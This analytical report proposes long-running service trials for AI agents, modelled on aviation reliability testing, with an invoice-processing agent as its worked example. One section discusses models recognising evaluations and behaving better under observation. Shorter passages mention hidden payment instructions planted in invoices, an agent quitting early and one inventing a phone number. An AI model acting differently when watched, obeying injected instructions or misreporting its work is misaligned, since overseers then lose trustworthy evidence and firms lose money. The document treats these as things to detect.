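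For the invoice agent, the profile might look like this if the five firms together receive 5,000 invoices and related documents during the trial.

| Document | Share | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice that matches its order | 85% | 4,250 |
| Invoice with a different price or quantity | 7% | 350 |
| Invoice with no order | 5% | 250 |
| Credit note | 2% | 100 |
| Duplicate invoice | 0.6% | 30 |
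| Invoice with new bank details | 0.4% | 20 |

A service trial doesn't need assigned test cases, because the firms' real work determines the mix of cases. The profile is still useful for choosing the firms. If most of the intended customers are builders, whose suppliers often deliver part of an order at a time, five law offices would be a poor sample. A later buyer can also compare the profile with its own invoices to judge how far the results apply.

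Musa found that the proportions are usually not difficult to estimate. The business side of an organisation often already has the data, or an earlier release or a similar system may supply them. Otherwise, people can make reasonable estimates. He considered even an inaccurate profile much better than none. The proportions are easy to estimate for invoices because each firm's accounts record last year's mix.

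Some operations are important despite being rare. A request to pay into a new bank account may be fraudulent, for example, but 20 examples across five firms is only about four per firm. Musa adjusts the proportions for critical operations, and the observers could do the same by adding, say, 30 invented requests. They should report these results separately so that the extra cases don't distort the fault rate for ordinary work.

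A four-week trial will usually include one month-end but no year-end, when accounts departments do some of their most unusual work. The firms could start on different dates so that at least one reaches the end of a quarter during the trial. The developer should still state that the trial provides no evidence about year-end work.

A more basic objection is that many agents have no bounded range of use. The same general-purpose agent might handle invoices in one office and plan holidays in another, and no sample of firms could represent everything people ask of it. The only workable answer seems to be to limit the trial and its conclusions to a named kind of work, such as processing supplier invoices in English at firms with fewer than 200 employees. Similarly, in aviation, EASA expects the test schedule to match the aircraft's intended operations and the limits in its certification.

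Under this approach, a buyer who uses the agent for payroll would get little assurance from a trial on invoices, and a developer who wanted to cover 20 kinds of work might need 20 trials. General-purpose agents would therefore probably go on sale without trials of most of their uses.

Naming the work in advance also prevents arguments about what the result means. Kapoor and colleagues recall that people disagreed about the compiler that Claude agents wrote for Anthropic. Enthusiasts compared it with what earlier agents could do, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Both groups could cite the same program because Anthropic had not made clear which ability it was measuring.

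### Fixing the configuration

An agent's configuration is everything its developer can set, including the model version, the scaffold, the written instructions, the tools and their permissions. The exact wording of the instructions is included because Rabanser and colleagues found that several models did worse when someone reworded a request. If the model runs on another company's computers, that company must agree not to replace the model during the trial.

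An agent won't behave identically on every run, even when the test conditions are fixed. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allowed it, but repeated runs of the same task still differed. They suggest causes such as rounding in the calculations and the load on the provider's servers. A service trial should keep this variation, because customers will encounter it too.

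The memory file is an exception, since it is supposed to change. Each copy of the agent would start with an empty memory, as it would for a new customer. The firms should clear or shorten the file only when the manual calls for it, which is similar to how EASA wants manufacturers to treat aircraft batteries. The observers would save the file on the first and last days, much as a manufacturer that uses several sets of batteries reports the condition of each set at the start and the end.

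The hardest question is what to do when the configuration changes after the trial. Developers often replace a model within months. Anthropic, for example, used three successive models in its office shop during 2025. If every change required another 800 hours, many agents would be out of date before they finished, but with no retesting at all, a developer could complete the trial with one model and sell the agent with another.

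Aviation suggests a middle course. Boeing needed a separate programme for the 787 with different engines, but EASA accepts small differences if the manufacturer describes and justifies them. Musa advises a regression test after each significant change to software, which means running earlier tests again to see whether the change has broken anything. A rule for agents could combine these ideas:

- **A new or retrained model** requires a new trial of the full length, because its effects could appear anywhere in the work.
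- **A change to the memory system, the tools or their permissions** requires a shorter trial, perhaps 160 hours at one firm, together with a regression test.
- **A change to the wording of the instructions** requires a regression test that includes every fault found in the trial.
- **An update to a firm's own accounting software** requires nothing, because the agent will meet such updates in use.

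The boundaries are debatable, because a new sentence in the instructions might change the agent's behaviour more than a minor model update, and nobody can reliably predict whether it will. The regression test is a partial safeguard, since an unexpectedly poor result could trigger a longer trial. Firms could keep using the old version during that trial if the supplier still offers it.

An agent can also become less reliable when the software and documents around it change, even if its own configuration stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend retesting agents at regular intervals. For the invoice agent, an annual regression test might be enough if the firms also report serious faults as they occur.

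### The schedule and the people

The agent should be on duty whenever the firm is open and take work as it arrives. It should not be able to declare the job finished, as one of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did seven hours before its deadline. Each copy would run for 160 hours, slightly longer than the 150-hour minimum for most aircraft. Using five copies would expose the agent to different offices. Each copy would stay in the same office for four weeks so that any false notes in its memory have time to cause harm.

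Hours alone are a poor measure of how much the agent has done, because an invoice agent might wait all afternoon for a supplier's reply, as the app-building agent waited for Apple. Musa recommends counting failures per "natural unit", such as a telephone call or a page of output, because customers care about these more directly than about hours. The invoice trial should report faults per thousand invoices as well as per agent-hour.

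A 40-hour week also leaves out nights. That schedule suits this trial because staff need to be present to approve payments, but it would not support a claim that the agent can safely run unattended overnight.

The firms' ordinary accounts staff should operate the agent, with the manual and training that any customer would receive. The developer's engineers should not operate it, because they know which requests confuse it and would avoid them without thinking. The engineers could answer questions through the normal support line, and the observers would log each call. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in. Without that record, nobody can separate the agent's work from the help it received.

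Staff approval is the trial's main protection. Rabanser and colleagues describe a human reviewer as a "reliability backstop" and suggest this is why coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes. Staff should check every payment, not just those the agent is unsure about. On one of their two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that models had not become noticeably better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest had become worse.

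Staff approval makes the agent's errors harder to measure, however. If staff catch every error, the trial could appear faultless even though the agent made dozens. If they get used to clicking "approve", errors could pass without anyone recording them. The observers should therefore judge each payment the agent proposed, whether or not staff stopped it, and an outside accountant should recheck a random sample of the approved payments. This would show how often the agent is wrong and how often staff notice.

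### Abnormal conditions and deliberate misuse

Some faults may be too rare to occur during the trial, so the observers could introduce them deliberately. They could make the accounting system unavailable for an afternoon, supply a barely legible scan, or change a supplier's date format. They should keep such faults roughly as common as in ordinary use, as EASA advises for its basic category. Rabanser and colleagues made one in five tool calls fail when comparing models, but that rate would cause far more outages during the month than ordinary use would.

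The observers should also make sure that the trial includes invoices on which the amount due differs from the amount printed, for example because of a discount or a missing delivery. When Rabanser and colleagues looked for broken rules in simulated airline bookings, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model. The finance manager at each firm would know about the invented invoices and cancel them before payment, but the accounts staff would not be told, because they might check those invoices with unusual care.

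A trial of this kind provides little evidence about deliberate misuse. An attacker might hide an instruction in an invoice to pay a different account. An agent could process 5,000 legitimate invoices correctly and still follow such an instruction the first time it encountered one. Attackers look for the weakest point and return to it, so how often a weakness appears in ordinary use doesn't predict how often they will exploit it.

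The developer should therefore test resistance to attack separately, by having specialists try to break the agent before the trial begins. Rabanser and colleagues also leave attacks out of their study of reliability. For invoices, the operational profile should still include crude frauds, because accounts departments receive them as part of their normal work, but not determined attacks by someone who has studied the agent.

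### Whether the agent notices

An aircraft behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may recognise a test and act differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called *EvalDetectBench* to measure how well models distinguish records of evaluations from records of ordinary use. They report that the most advanced models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them.

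*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probe did so with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models examined. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The result shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it.

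The problem has already affected real assessments. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether an advanced model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

It is still hard to tell how aware a particular model is of being tested. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in their measurements depended on which model had produced the examples of ordinary use, and that this choice could change how the models ranked. Prompts that worked well for detecting awareness in one model sometimes did little better than chance in another. A developer should be cautious about using one such measurement to claim that its agent rarely notices tests.

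Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, partly because hiding a test from a capable model is increasingly difficult and later models may read about published evaluations during other tasks. They also argued that awareness matters mainly when evaluators want to know how a model chooses to behave. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test.

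The practical reason also applies to a service trial, but the second argument doesn't. A service trial is meant to show how the agent usually works, including whether it takes shortcuts. If an agent checked every total twice because the trial looked like a graded test, it would seem more careful than it is with customers.

A service trial gives an agent fewer clues that it is being tested than a benchmark does, because most of the invoices come from real suppliers and paying them settles real debts. The staff's approval of each payment might be a clue, but customers who keep that arrangement will give the agent the same clue in service. The invented invoices are the most likely to look artificial, which is another reason to use few of them.

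The developer should give the agent the same instructions that customers will use, without saying whether it is on trial. The developer should also not tell the agent how observers will score it. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that giving their agent this information encouraged it to invent a telephone number.

The observers could also measure how easily the agent could recognise the trial. Following the method of Li and colleagues, they could mix records from the trial with records from ordinary use and ask the model to tell them apart. They could check more directly by comparing fault rates during the trial with those in the first months after release. A sharp rise after release would suggest that the agent had behaved unusually well under observation, although a different mix of customers could also cause it. None of these checks would completely rule out the possibility that the agent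 recognised the trial without revealing it.

### Recording faults and deciding when to stop

The scaffold can record every action the agent takes, but someone has to decide which actions were failures. Musa defines a failure as any departure from what users need, and distinguishes it from the software defect that causes it. By this definition, the agent has failed if it enters an invoice correctly but under a code that nobody in the firm can find, even if it followed its instructions exactly.

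People may disagree about such cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot study of seven AI applications, most of whose details NIST (2025) sets out in a report. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken a rule, the annotators could not tell in 111, or 15%. The organisers of a service trial should therefore agree on definitions before it begins. For the invoice agent, a serious fault could be any of the following:

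- proposing a payment to the wrong account, or of an amount wrong by more than 1%;
- proposing to pay the same invoice twice;
- sending confidential information outside the firm;
- deleting or altering accounting records without permission;
- trying to get round the approval step.

A proposed payment would count as a major fault even if staff rejected it. Other faults, such as a wrong expense code or an unnecessary question, would go in the log as minor. The log would give the time, the invoice, the agent's action, the correction and any help from a person. It should also include harmless oddities, because they may be early signs of something worse.

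Some faults need a quicker response than a weekly reading of the log allows. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second AI agent that watches the first and reports anything unusual at once. The second agent can make mistakes too, so it should supplement the accountant's sample, not replace it.

The aircraft rules set no maximum number of failures, but Musa offers a more exact method. Testers plot each failure on a chart divided into "accept", "continue" and "reject" regions. Failures in quick succession move the result towards rejection, and long gaps between them move it towards acceptance. In his telephone example, the first two failures fell in the "continue" region and the third in "accept", because enough calls had gone through by then to meet the chosen standard.

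Such a chart can save time, but early acceptance is risky for an agent with a memory, because its first 50 hours may be its best, before its notes go out of date. The invoice trial could use a simpler rule. A serious fault at any firm stops all five copies, because they share the same configuration and may share the fault. If the examiner finds that the cause lay outside the agent, such as a supplier's error that even a careful clerk could not have noticed, the trial continues from where it stopped. Otherwise, the developer must change the configuration to correct the fault, or the agent fails the trial. After a change, the count returns to zero, and the agent passes only when a single configuration has completed all 800 hours without a serious fault.

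This is stricter than the aircraft rules, and it gives the developer a strong reason to argue that a fault wasn't serious. An examiner who doesn't work for the developer should therefore decide which faults are serious. What 800 hours without a serious fault would prove is a separate statistical question.

At the end of the trial, the examiner should read each memory file in full. A false note about a supplier is easy to dismiss as minor if the supplier hasn't sent an invoice since the note was written. Engine makers similarly dismissed early signs of trouble in the Boeing 777's ground tests. The examiner should ask what would happen if the note stayed in the file for a year.

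### The final report

The report should describe the configuration, compare the planned profile with the work that arrived, and list the hours, invoices, faults and interventions. It should then state whether the agent, its manual or the firms' procedures need to change. If staff at three firms misunderstood the same warning, for example, a clearer manual might be enough. Kapoor and colleagues would also include the cost, since an agent often does better with a larger budget, and a customer who spends less may get worse results.

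They also recommend publishing the agent's logs so that others can check the conclusions, but firms are unlikely to let anyone publish their invoices. An examiner with access to everything could instead publish the counts, a description of each serious fault, and enough invented examples to show how the other faults arose. Outsiders would then have to trust the examiner, much as passengers trust an aviation regulator that reads reports they never see.

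### Existing arrangements in Europe and the United States

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act allows developers to test "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, in real conditions before putting them on the market. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. An invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so its developer could run a trial without using Article 60.

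In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article to cover high-risk AI under a further group of EU product laws and to confirm that developers may test alone or with prospective customers. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, under a plan agreed between the developer and the authorities. Each member state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for trying out new AI systems) in operation by August 2027, and the sandbox may include tests in real conditions.

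The amendment did not change the article's other conditions. Under the original Act, the people affected must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Compliance Kit's *Real-World Testing (Article 60)*, an undated glossary, limits the test to six months, with one possible six-month extension. It also lists a means of stopping the test after a critical incident. In its example, which is similar in form to the invoice trial, a developer tests a candidate-scoring tool with five customers who are really hiring.

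Article 60 sets a maximum length for tests, whereas the aircraft rules set a minimum, because its conditions are largely meant to protect people from an unproven system. It permits tests but does not require them. Its conditions would still be worth borrowing for a service trial. In the invoice trial, the five firms would consent, but their suppliers would have no say. A mistaken payment is also hard to recover after it leaves the bank, so staff need to be able to disregard the agent's proposal before the money is sent.

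In the United States, NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) includes a form of realistic use. Five organisations submitted the seven applications in its pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each was a chatbot for planning meals, planning trips or discussing television series without giving away the plot. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with "red teams" that tried to make them break their rules, and with field testers who used them normally. A NIST design document describes the field testing as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions".

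Field testers chatted with an application until they had the information they wanted, then rated its accuracy and helpfulness and said how likely they were to use it again. The invoice trial could use a similar questionnaire, because staff who find an agent tiresome may quietly do the work themselves, and the log might not show a problem.

The pilot's example results show how much the type of testing can matter. For one meal planner, NIST calculated a risk score of 6.3 out of 10 with fixed prompts but only 2.8 in field testing. For one television application, the score rose from 2.3 with fixed prompts to 4.3 in field testing, so ordinary users met more trouble than the prompts had revealed. These results are illustrative and come from a small pilot, and NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other.

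GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out that ARIA is not a certification programme, so no application passes or fails. Its field tests also consist of separate conversations with chatbots, so they could reveal a misleading recipe but not a memory file that gets worse over four weeks.

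## How much could a trial of a given length show?

A trial of a few hundred hours will probably reveal a fault that occurs about once in 100 hours, and will almost certainly miss one that occurs once in 100,000 hours. A simple model gives the odds for faults in between by assuming that a fault is equally likely in every hour of operation. This assumption is reasonable for some faults but poor for those that develop as an agent's memory fills up.

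### The constant-rate model

Suppose a fault occurs at random, on average once every m hours. The chance of seeing it at least once in a trial of T hours is 1 − e^(−T/m). That chance is 63% if the trial lasts m hours and 95% if it lasts 3m hours.

Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software can be described this way because its inputs are random, even though a program doesn't wear out and its faults are there from the start. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of a failure within T hours is about 1 − exp(−KpT). The model therefore works for counts of invoices as well as for hours.

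The table gives the chance of seeing a fault at least once.

| Mean interval between occurrences | 150 hours | 300 hours | 800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 95% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 hours | 53% | 78% | 98% |
| 500 hours | 26% | 45% | 80% |
| 5,000 hours | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 26,000 hours | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3% |

A trial that reveals no faults doesn't prove that there are none. If the fault rate is r per hour, the chance of seeing no faults in T hours is exp(−rT). Setting that chance to 5% gives r of about 3/T, which is the usual 95% upper bound on the fault rate.

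In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) prefer to calculate how likely the system is to keep working. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees T hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is T/(T + t). After 150 hours without failure, the chance of another 150 is therefore 50%.

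### What 150 or 300 hours show about an aircraft

A fault-free programme of 150 hours limits the fault rate to about one per 50 hours, and one of 300 hours limits it to about one per 100. These are weak limits. An aircraft that flew eight hours a day and averaged one fault every two weeks would still have about a one in four chance of completing 150 hours without a fault. AFIT's *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice* warns that this kind of bound may be of little use to decision-makers after a short test with no failures. Regulators would have found it hard to write a demanding failure rate into section 21.35 without also requiring far more flying.

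Flight-test hours are more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none. The Eclipse 500's flaps failed or produced failure messages 18 times in about 100 hours, or once every five and a half hours. At that rate, ten hours of flying would have had an 84% chance of revealing the problem. The FAA's estimate of a 0.7 to 0.75 chance of finding the jet's moisture fault corresponds, for a 300-hour programme, to a mean interval of about 215 to 250 hours between occurrences. That interval applies only to flying in suitably varied weather, because in dry air the fault might hardly ever occur, however long the programme.

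The Boeing 787's batteries failed about once in 26,000 fleet hours, by the NTSB's figures, so a 300-hour programme had only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. That rate is based on two failures, but even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, the chance would have been only about 4%. Boeing's test aircraft had flown 4,800 hours by certification, enough for a 17% chance of revealing the fault. Boeing would have needed about 78,000 hours for a 95% chance.

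The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) counts three battery failures in under 250,000 flight hours, which lowers the chance of seeing a failure in a 300-hour programme to 0.4%. The third failure happened after Boeing had modified the battery installation, so this figure combines data from two designs.

The constant-rate model may not suit the battery fault well. All three failures happened in January, and the Japan Transport Safety Board thinks cold overnight stops may have contributed. Boeing did its function and reliability flying in summer, when the chance of a failure was probably even lower. The Boston aircraft had flown only 169 hours before its battery caught fire. If Boeing had happened to fit that battery to its test aircraft, a 300-hour programme might well have revealed the fault, but a battery without the same defect might have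 run for years.

### What 800 agent-hours show

If the invoice agent completes its 800 hours at five firms without a serious fault, the upper bound on its rate of serious faults is one per 267 hours. At 40 hours a week, that is about one every seven weeks at each firm. If 1,000 firms then used the agent, the trial result would be consistent with as many as 600 serious faults a month. The true number could be much lower, but the trial alone couldn't show that. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a sixth firm would have an 83% chance of getting through its first four weeks without a serious fault.

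The trial has an 80% chance of revealing a fault that occurs on average once every 500 hours, but only a 15% chance of revealing one that occurs once every 5,000 hours. An agent may have many rare faults, however. Suppose it has 20, each occurring on average once every 5,000 hours. Together they occur about once every 250 hours, so the trial has a 96% chance of revealing at least one. On average it reveals about three of the 20. The developer learns that the agent isn't good enough, but may correct only the faults that the trial revealed.

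Whether an agent passes also depends partly on luck. An agent that averages one serious fault every 500 hours has a 20% chance of completing the trial without one. A much better agent, averaging one every 1,600 hours, has a 39% chance of failing. The log of what went wrong is therefore probably more informative than whether the agent passed.

Counting invoices gives a similar result for the work as a whole. After 5,000 invoices without a serious fault, the upper bound on the fault rate is about one per 1,700 invoices. The bound is much weaker for rare kinds of work. Only 20 requests to change bank details are expected, and if the agent handles all of them correctly, its true error rate on such requests could still be as high as 14%. Adding 30 invented requests would be worthwhile because it lowers this bound to about 6%, but that is still high for a task that attracts fraud.

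### Why agent-hours are not interchangeable

ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* uses the example of 70 fans that ran for 200 hours each without a failure, a total of 14,000 hours. With 95% confidence, their mean time between failures is at least about 4,700 hours. This bound is sound if a fan is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its thousandth. But if the bearings wore out after 1,000 hours, a 200-hour trial would not reveal it.

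Agent-hours have the same weakness. A developer could reach 800 hours in under an hour by running 1,000 copies at once for 48 minutes each. The reported total would be the same as for longer runs, but the trial would show nothing about faults that appear only after the first hour.

| Arrangement | Total hours | Hours after a copy's first hour | Hours after a copy's first 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
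| 1,000 copies for 48 minutes | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Five copies for 160 hours | 800 | 795 | 300 |
| One copy for 800 hours | 800 | 799 | 700 |

Suppose the agent's serious faults come from false notes in its memory, and the fault rate rises steadily from zero at the start of a run to one per 100 hours at hour 160. Five copies running for 160 hours each would have four such faults on average, and a 98% chance of at least one. A thousand copies running for 48 minutes each would also total 800 hours, but would have only a 2% chance of at least one. When the fault rate rises this way and the total hours are fixed, the expected number of faults is proportional to the length of each run.

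A clean trial also gives less assurance about an agent's later weeks than about its first. After their first 100 hours each, the five copies run for a combined 300 hours, so the upper bound on the fault rate for that period is one per 100 hours, compared with one per 267 hours for the whole trial. The trial provides no direct evidence about the agent's behavior after hour 160.

Butler and Finelli write that if the failure rate changes with running time, testers must measure it separately at each time of interest, starting the system in a random state appropriate to that time. For an agent, this would mean starting test copies with memory files that other copies had built up over, say, six months. The developer could then test the agent with an old memory without waiting another six months. But a hundred copies of one old file would all start with the same false notes, so the developer would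 need files from many firms. Somebody would also need to have already run the agent for six months.

The five copies in the invoice trial have separate memories, but they share a model, a scaffold and a set of instructions. If an update to a common accounting package confuses one copy, it will probably confuse the others at the same time. If all five always met the same conditions and reacted in the same way, 800 agent-hours would provide no more evidence than 160, and the upper bound on the fault rate would be one fault per 53 hours. The five firms' invoices differ, so the actual bound should lie between one fault per 53 hours and one per 267, but it can't be narrowed further without knowing what causes the faults.

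Even programs written by different people tend to fail together, and copies of one agent have more in common than such programs do. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by the next more likely.

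Faults can also cluster within a single run because a confused agent tends to stay confused, as Khanal and colleagues point out. If one false note leads to ten wrong payments, the result is serious for the firm, but the payments are closer to one piece of evidence about the agent than to ten. The examiner should therefore count separate causes as well as incidents.

The number of firms matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose the agent misreads orders from a purchasing system that one firm in ten uses. The chance that none of the five firms uses it is 0.9^5, or 59%, and in that case running the agent at those firms for another year would not reveal the fault. Even if all five firms have no trouble, as many as 45% of firms could still have a problem specific to their own systems. One copy running for 800 hours would be worse at finding such problems, because it would cover only one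 firm. Short runs at 1,000 firms would be very good at finding faulty connections but too short to find stale notes. Five firms for four weeks is a compromise, and the number of firms is fairly small for finding problems specific to some firms' systems.

### Fixing faults during the trial

The calculations so far assume that the agent stays the same, but a developer will want to correct faults as they appear, and the fault rate should then fall. Engineers describe this fall with reliability-growth models. According to SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models*, J. T. Duane of General Electric observed a common pattern in 1962 in five kinds of equipment, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. The pattern applies when engineers modify the design promptly after each failure.

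In NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, the expected number of failures after t hours is a × t^b, where a and b are constants that engineers estimate from the failures so far. The current failure rate is a × b × t^(b − 1), which stays constant if b is 1 and falls over time if b is between 0 and 1. The growth slope, 1 − b, is typically 0.3 to 0.6 in industry.

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent corrects each fault as it occurs, and that a and b are both 0.5.

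| Hours so far | Expected faults so far | Current mean interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 40 hours |
| 400 | 10 | 80 hours |
| 800 | 14 | 113 hours |

Over the whole 800 hours, the agent has a fault every 57 hours on average. That average includes faults in earlier versions that the developer has since corrected, and the latest version runs about twice as long between faults. Each doubling of that interval takes four times as much testing. At the same rate of improvement, the developer would need about 4,400 hours of testing to reach one fault per 267 hours, and about 1.6 million to reach one per 5,000 hours.

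The Crow-AMSAA model has the same growth pattern. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains that, unlike Duane's original, it has a statistical basis. Engineers can use the model to calculate confidence intervals, which matter here because 14 faults is a small number from which to estimate a trend.

Real software shows similar diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. That is a growth slope of about 0.53. They explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so each later correction reduces the failure rate by less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

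A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that most growth models assume perfect corrections or average out the setbacks, which they consider unacceptable where safety is at stake. They see no way to gain confidence in a correction except to run the software for a long time without the correction causing a failure. This risk is particularly relevant to agents because a new sentence in the instructions can affect work unrelated to the original fault. If the developer replaces the model, there is little reason to expect the old trend to continue.

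A growth model is therefore most useful before the service trial, when the developer is still correcting faults and wants to know whether the agent is ready. During the trial itself, resetting the count after each change is safer because it doesn't depend on the correction having worked, although it discards information about earlier versions.

A developer could also get a poor agent through the trial by repeating it enough times. Suppose the agent has a serious fault every 500 hours on average and the developer's corrections don't lower that rate. Each attempt at 800 clean hours has a 20% chance of success, so five attempts have a 68% chance of producing at least one pass. The examiner should report every attempt, because the 3/T bound is too favourable when someone has picked the clean run out of several.

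### Rare disasters

No practical trial can certify that a disaster is extremely rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite the FAA's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior knowledge of a system would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for a billion more. Running many copies at once would still take too long. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

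An invoice agent may not need to be as reliable as an aircraft's controls, and it is easier to test because a developer can replay old invoices quickly and in parallel. Butler and Finelli accept that very high reliability can be measurable if a system is normally slow and testers can run it much faster. Three million replayed invoices without a wrong payment would put the rate of wrong payments at no more than about one in a million. But a person or program would have to check all three million results with almost no mistakes, and the replay would leave out the staff, changing software and ageing memory that a service trial is meant to include. A firm that couldn't survive one very large mistaken payment would do better to cap what the agent can pay.

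## What would a service trial cost, and would staged release tell us as much for less?

The 800-hour trial of the invoice agent would probably cost about $100,000, most of it for people's time. In a staged release, a developer gives the agent to a few customers first, then widens access while finding and fixing problems. A staged release would produce many more hours of use for less money, but customers would bear more of the risk and the developer would control most of the evidence.

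### The FAA's calculation for small jets

In its 2010 proposal to extend function and reliability testing to small jets, the FAA put the cost of a 165-hour programme at $317,066, or about $1,900 an hour. The 165 hours are the 150-hour minimum plus the average extension of 10%. For an aircraft with a new type of engine, the FAA doubled both the hours and the cost, to 330 hours and $634,132. A manufacturer of a somewhat heavier jet supplied most of the data. Eclipse's costs were unavailable because the company had gone into liquidation.

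The benefit came from a single Eclipse 500 fault, the moisture that froze in the airspeed probes. In the final rule, the FAA estimated that this problem cost $2.5 million across the 264 aircraft registered in the United States, or about $9,500 each. It multiplied the total by 0.7, its lower estimate of the chance that a full programme would have found the fault. It then discounted the result at 7% a year for the year and a half between certification and the deadline for correcting the aircraft:

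$2.5 million × 0.7 ÷ 1.07^1.5 = $1.6 million

The FAA claimed that benefits would be three to six times the costs, but it used the undiscounted benefit of about $1.8 million. After discounting, the benefit is about five times the cost of the shorter programme and 2.5 times the cost of the longer one. The Eclipse 500 would have needed the longer programme, so 2.5 is the fairer figure for that aircraft.

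A more serious weakness is that the FAA began with an aircraft it already knew to be faulty, whereas a manufacturer planning a programme doesn't know whether its design has such a fault. With a 0.7 chance of detection, the 165-hour programme breaks even if about one new design in five has a fault this expensive, and the 330-hour programme breaks even if two in five do. A single aircraft isn't enough to estimate how common such faults are.

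The FAA called its benefit figure partial, and the figure leaves out the jet's other problems and any accidents. But the calculation treats the whole $2.5 million as avoidable, although Eclipse would have had to redesign the probe even if it had found the fault early. The FAA also based its cost estimate on hourly flying costs, so the estimate presumably leaves out the cost of delivering aircraft later.

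These figures apply only to small jets. An airliner burns more fuel and needs a larger test crew, so its 150 or 300 hours of testing must cost much more. Faults in an airliner are also more expensive to correct after delivery, so the ratio of benefit to cost could be higher or lower than for a small jet.

### Running the agent and paying the people

Running an agent is cheap by comparison. The iPhone app trial cost about $1,000, but Kapoor and colleagues report that building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking for Apple's reply every five minutes instead of the scaffold's usual 30. The researchers think changes to the scaffold could have cut the total to a tenth.

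Anthropic's compiler project was much larger. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. If all 16 ran day and night, the total was about 5,400 agent-hours at less than $4 an hour. Kapoor and colleagues also list a 25-hour software project that cost about $200, or $8 an hour.

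These rates are close to the app trial's $3 to $35 an hour. At $3 to $35 an hour, the invoice agent's 800 hours would cost $2,400 to $28,000.

People's time would cost more. Kapoor and colleagues needed about eight person-hours to set up one agent, and then checked on it daily. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and working environment that kept his agents on track. Connecting an agent to the live accounts of five firms would surely take longer than setting up one computer. The table gives assumed hours for the invoice trial, which handles 5,000 documents.

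| Work | Assumption | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and dry runs | 40 hours at each firm | 200 |
| Approval by the firms' staff | 3 minutes per document | 250 |
| Observers' checks and log reading | 6 minutes per document | 500 |
| Outside accountant's sample | 500 documents at 6 minutes each | 50 |
| Examiner's analysis and report | Includes reading the five memory files | 100 |
| Total | | 1,100 |

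At $75 an hour including overheads, this comes to $82,500. The whole trial would cost between about $85,000 and $110,000, with labor making up at least three quarters of the total. A cheaper model would therefore save little, while using fewer observers would save more but cause the trial to miss more faults. The estimate probably overstates the extra cost to the firms, because their staff would have spent time on these invoices anyway.

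The stopping rule could raise the cost considerably. If a serious fault resets the count to zero, and faults occur at random once every m hours on average, the expected running time to complete T clean hours is m × (e^(T/m) − 1). An agent with one serious fault every 1,600 hours would need about 1,040 hours to complete 800 clean ones. An agent with one every 500 hours would need about 1,980 hours if the developer's corrections didn't help, and its trial would cost between $177,000 and $240,000. Aircraft programmes avoid this problem because a fault doesn't normally reset the count.

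Whether the trial is worth $100,000 depends on how many customers the agent will have. Suppose 1,000 firms will use the agent, and it has a fault that occurs once every 500 hours, which the trial has an 80% chance of revealing. The trial pays for itself if that fault would otherwise cost each firm more than $125. Like the FAA's calculation, this one assumes that the fault exists. It also weighs the developer's spending against losses that would fall mostly on its customers, so a developer might reasonably decline to run a trial that would be worthwhile overall.

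Cost would be the biggest problem for small developers and for general-purpose agents. Separate trials for 20 kinds of work would cost about $2 million. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but a new company with ten employees could not.

### Delay

Developers may worry more about time than money. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

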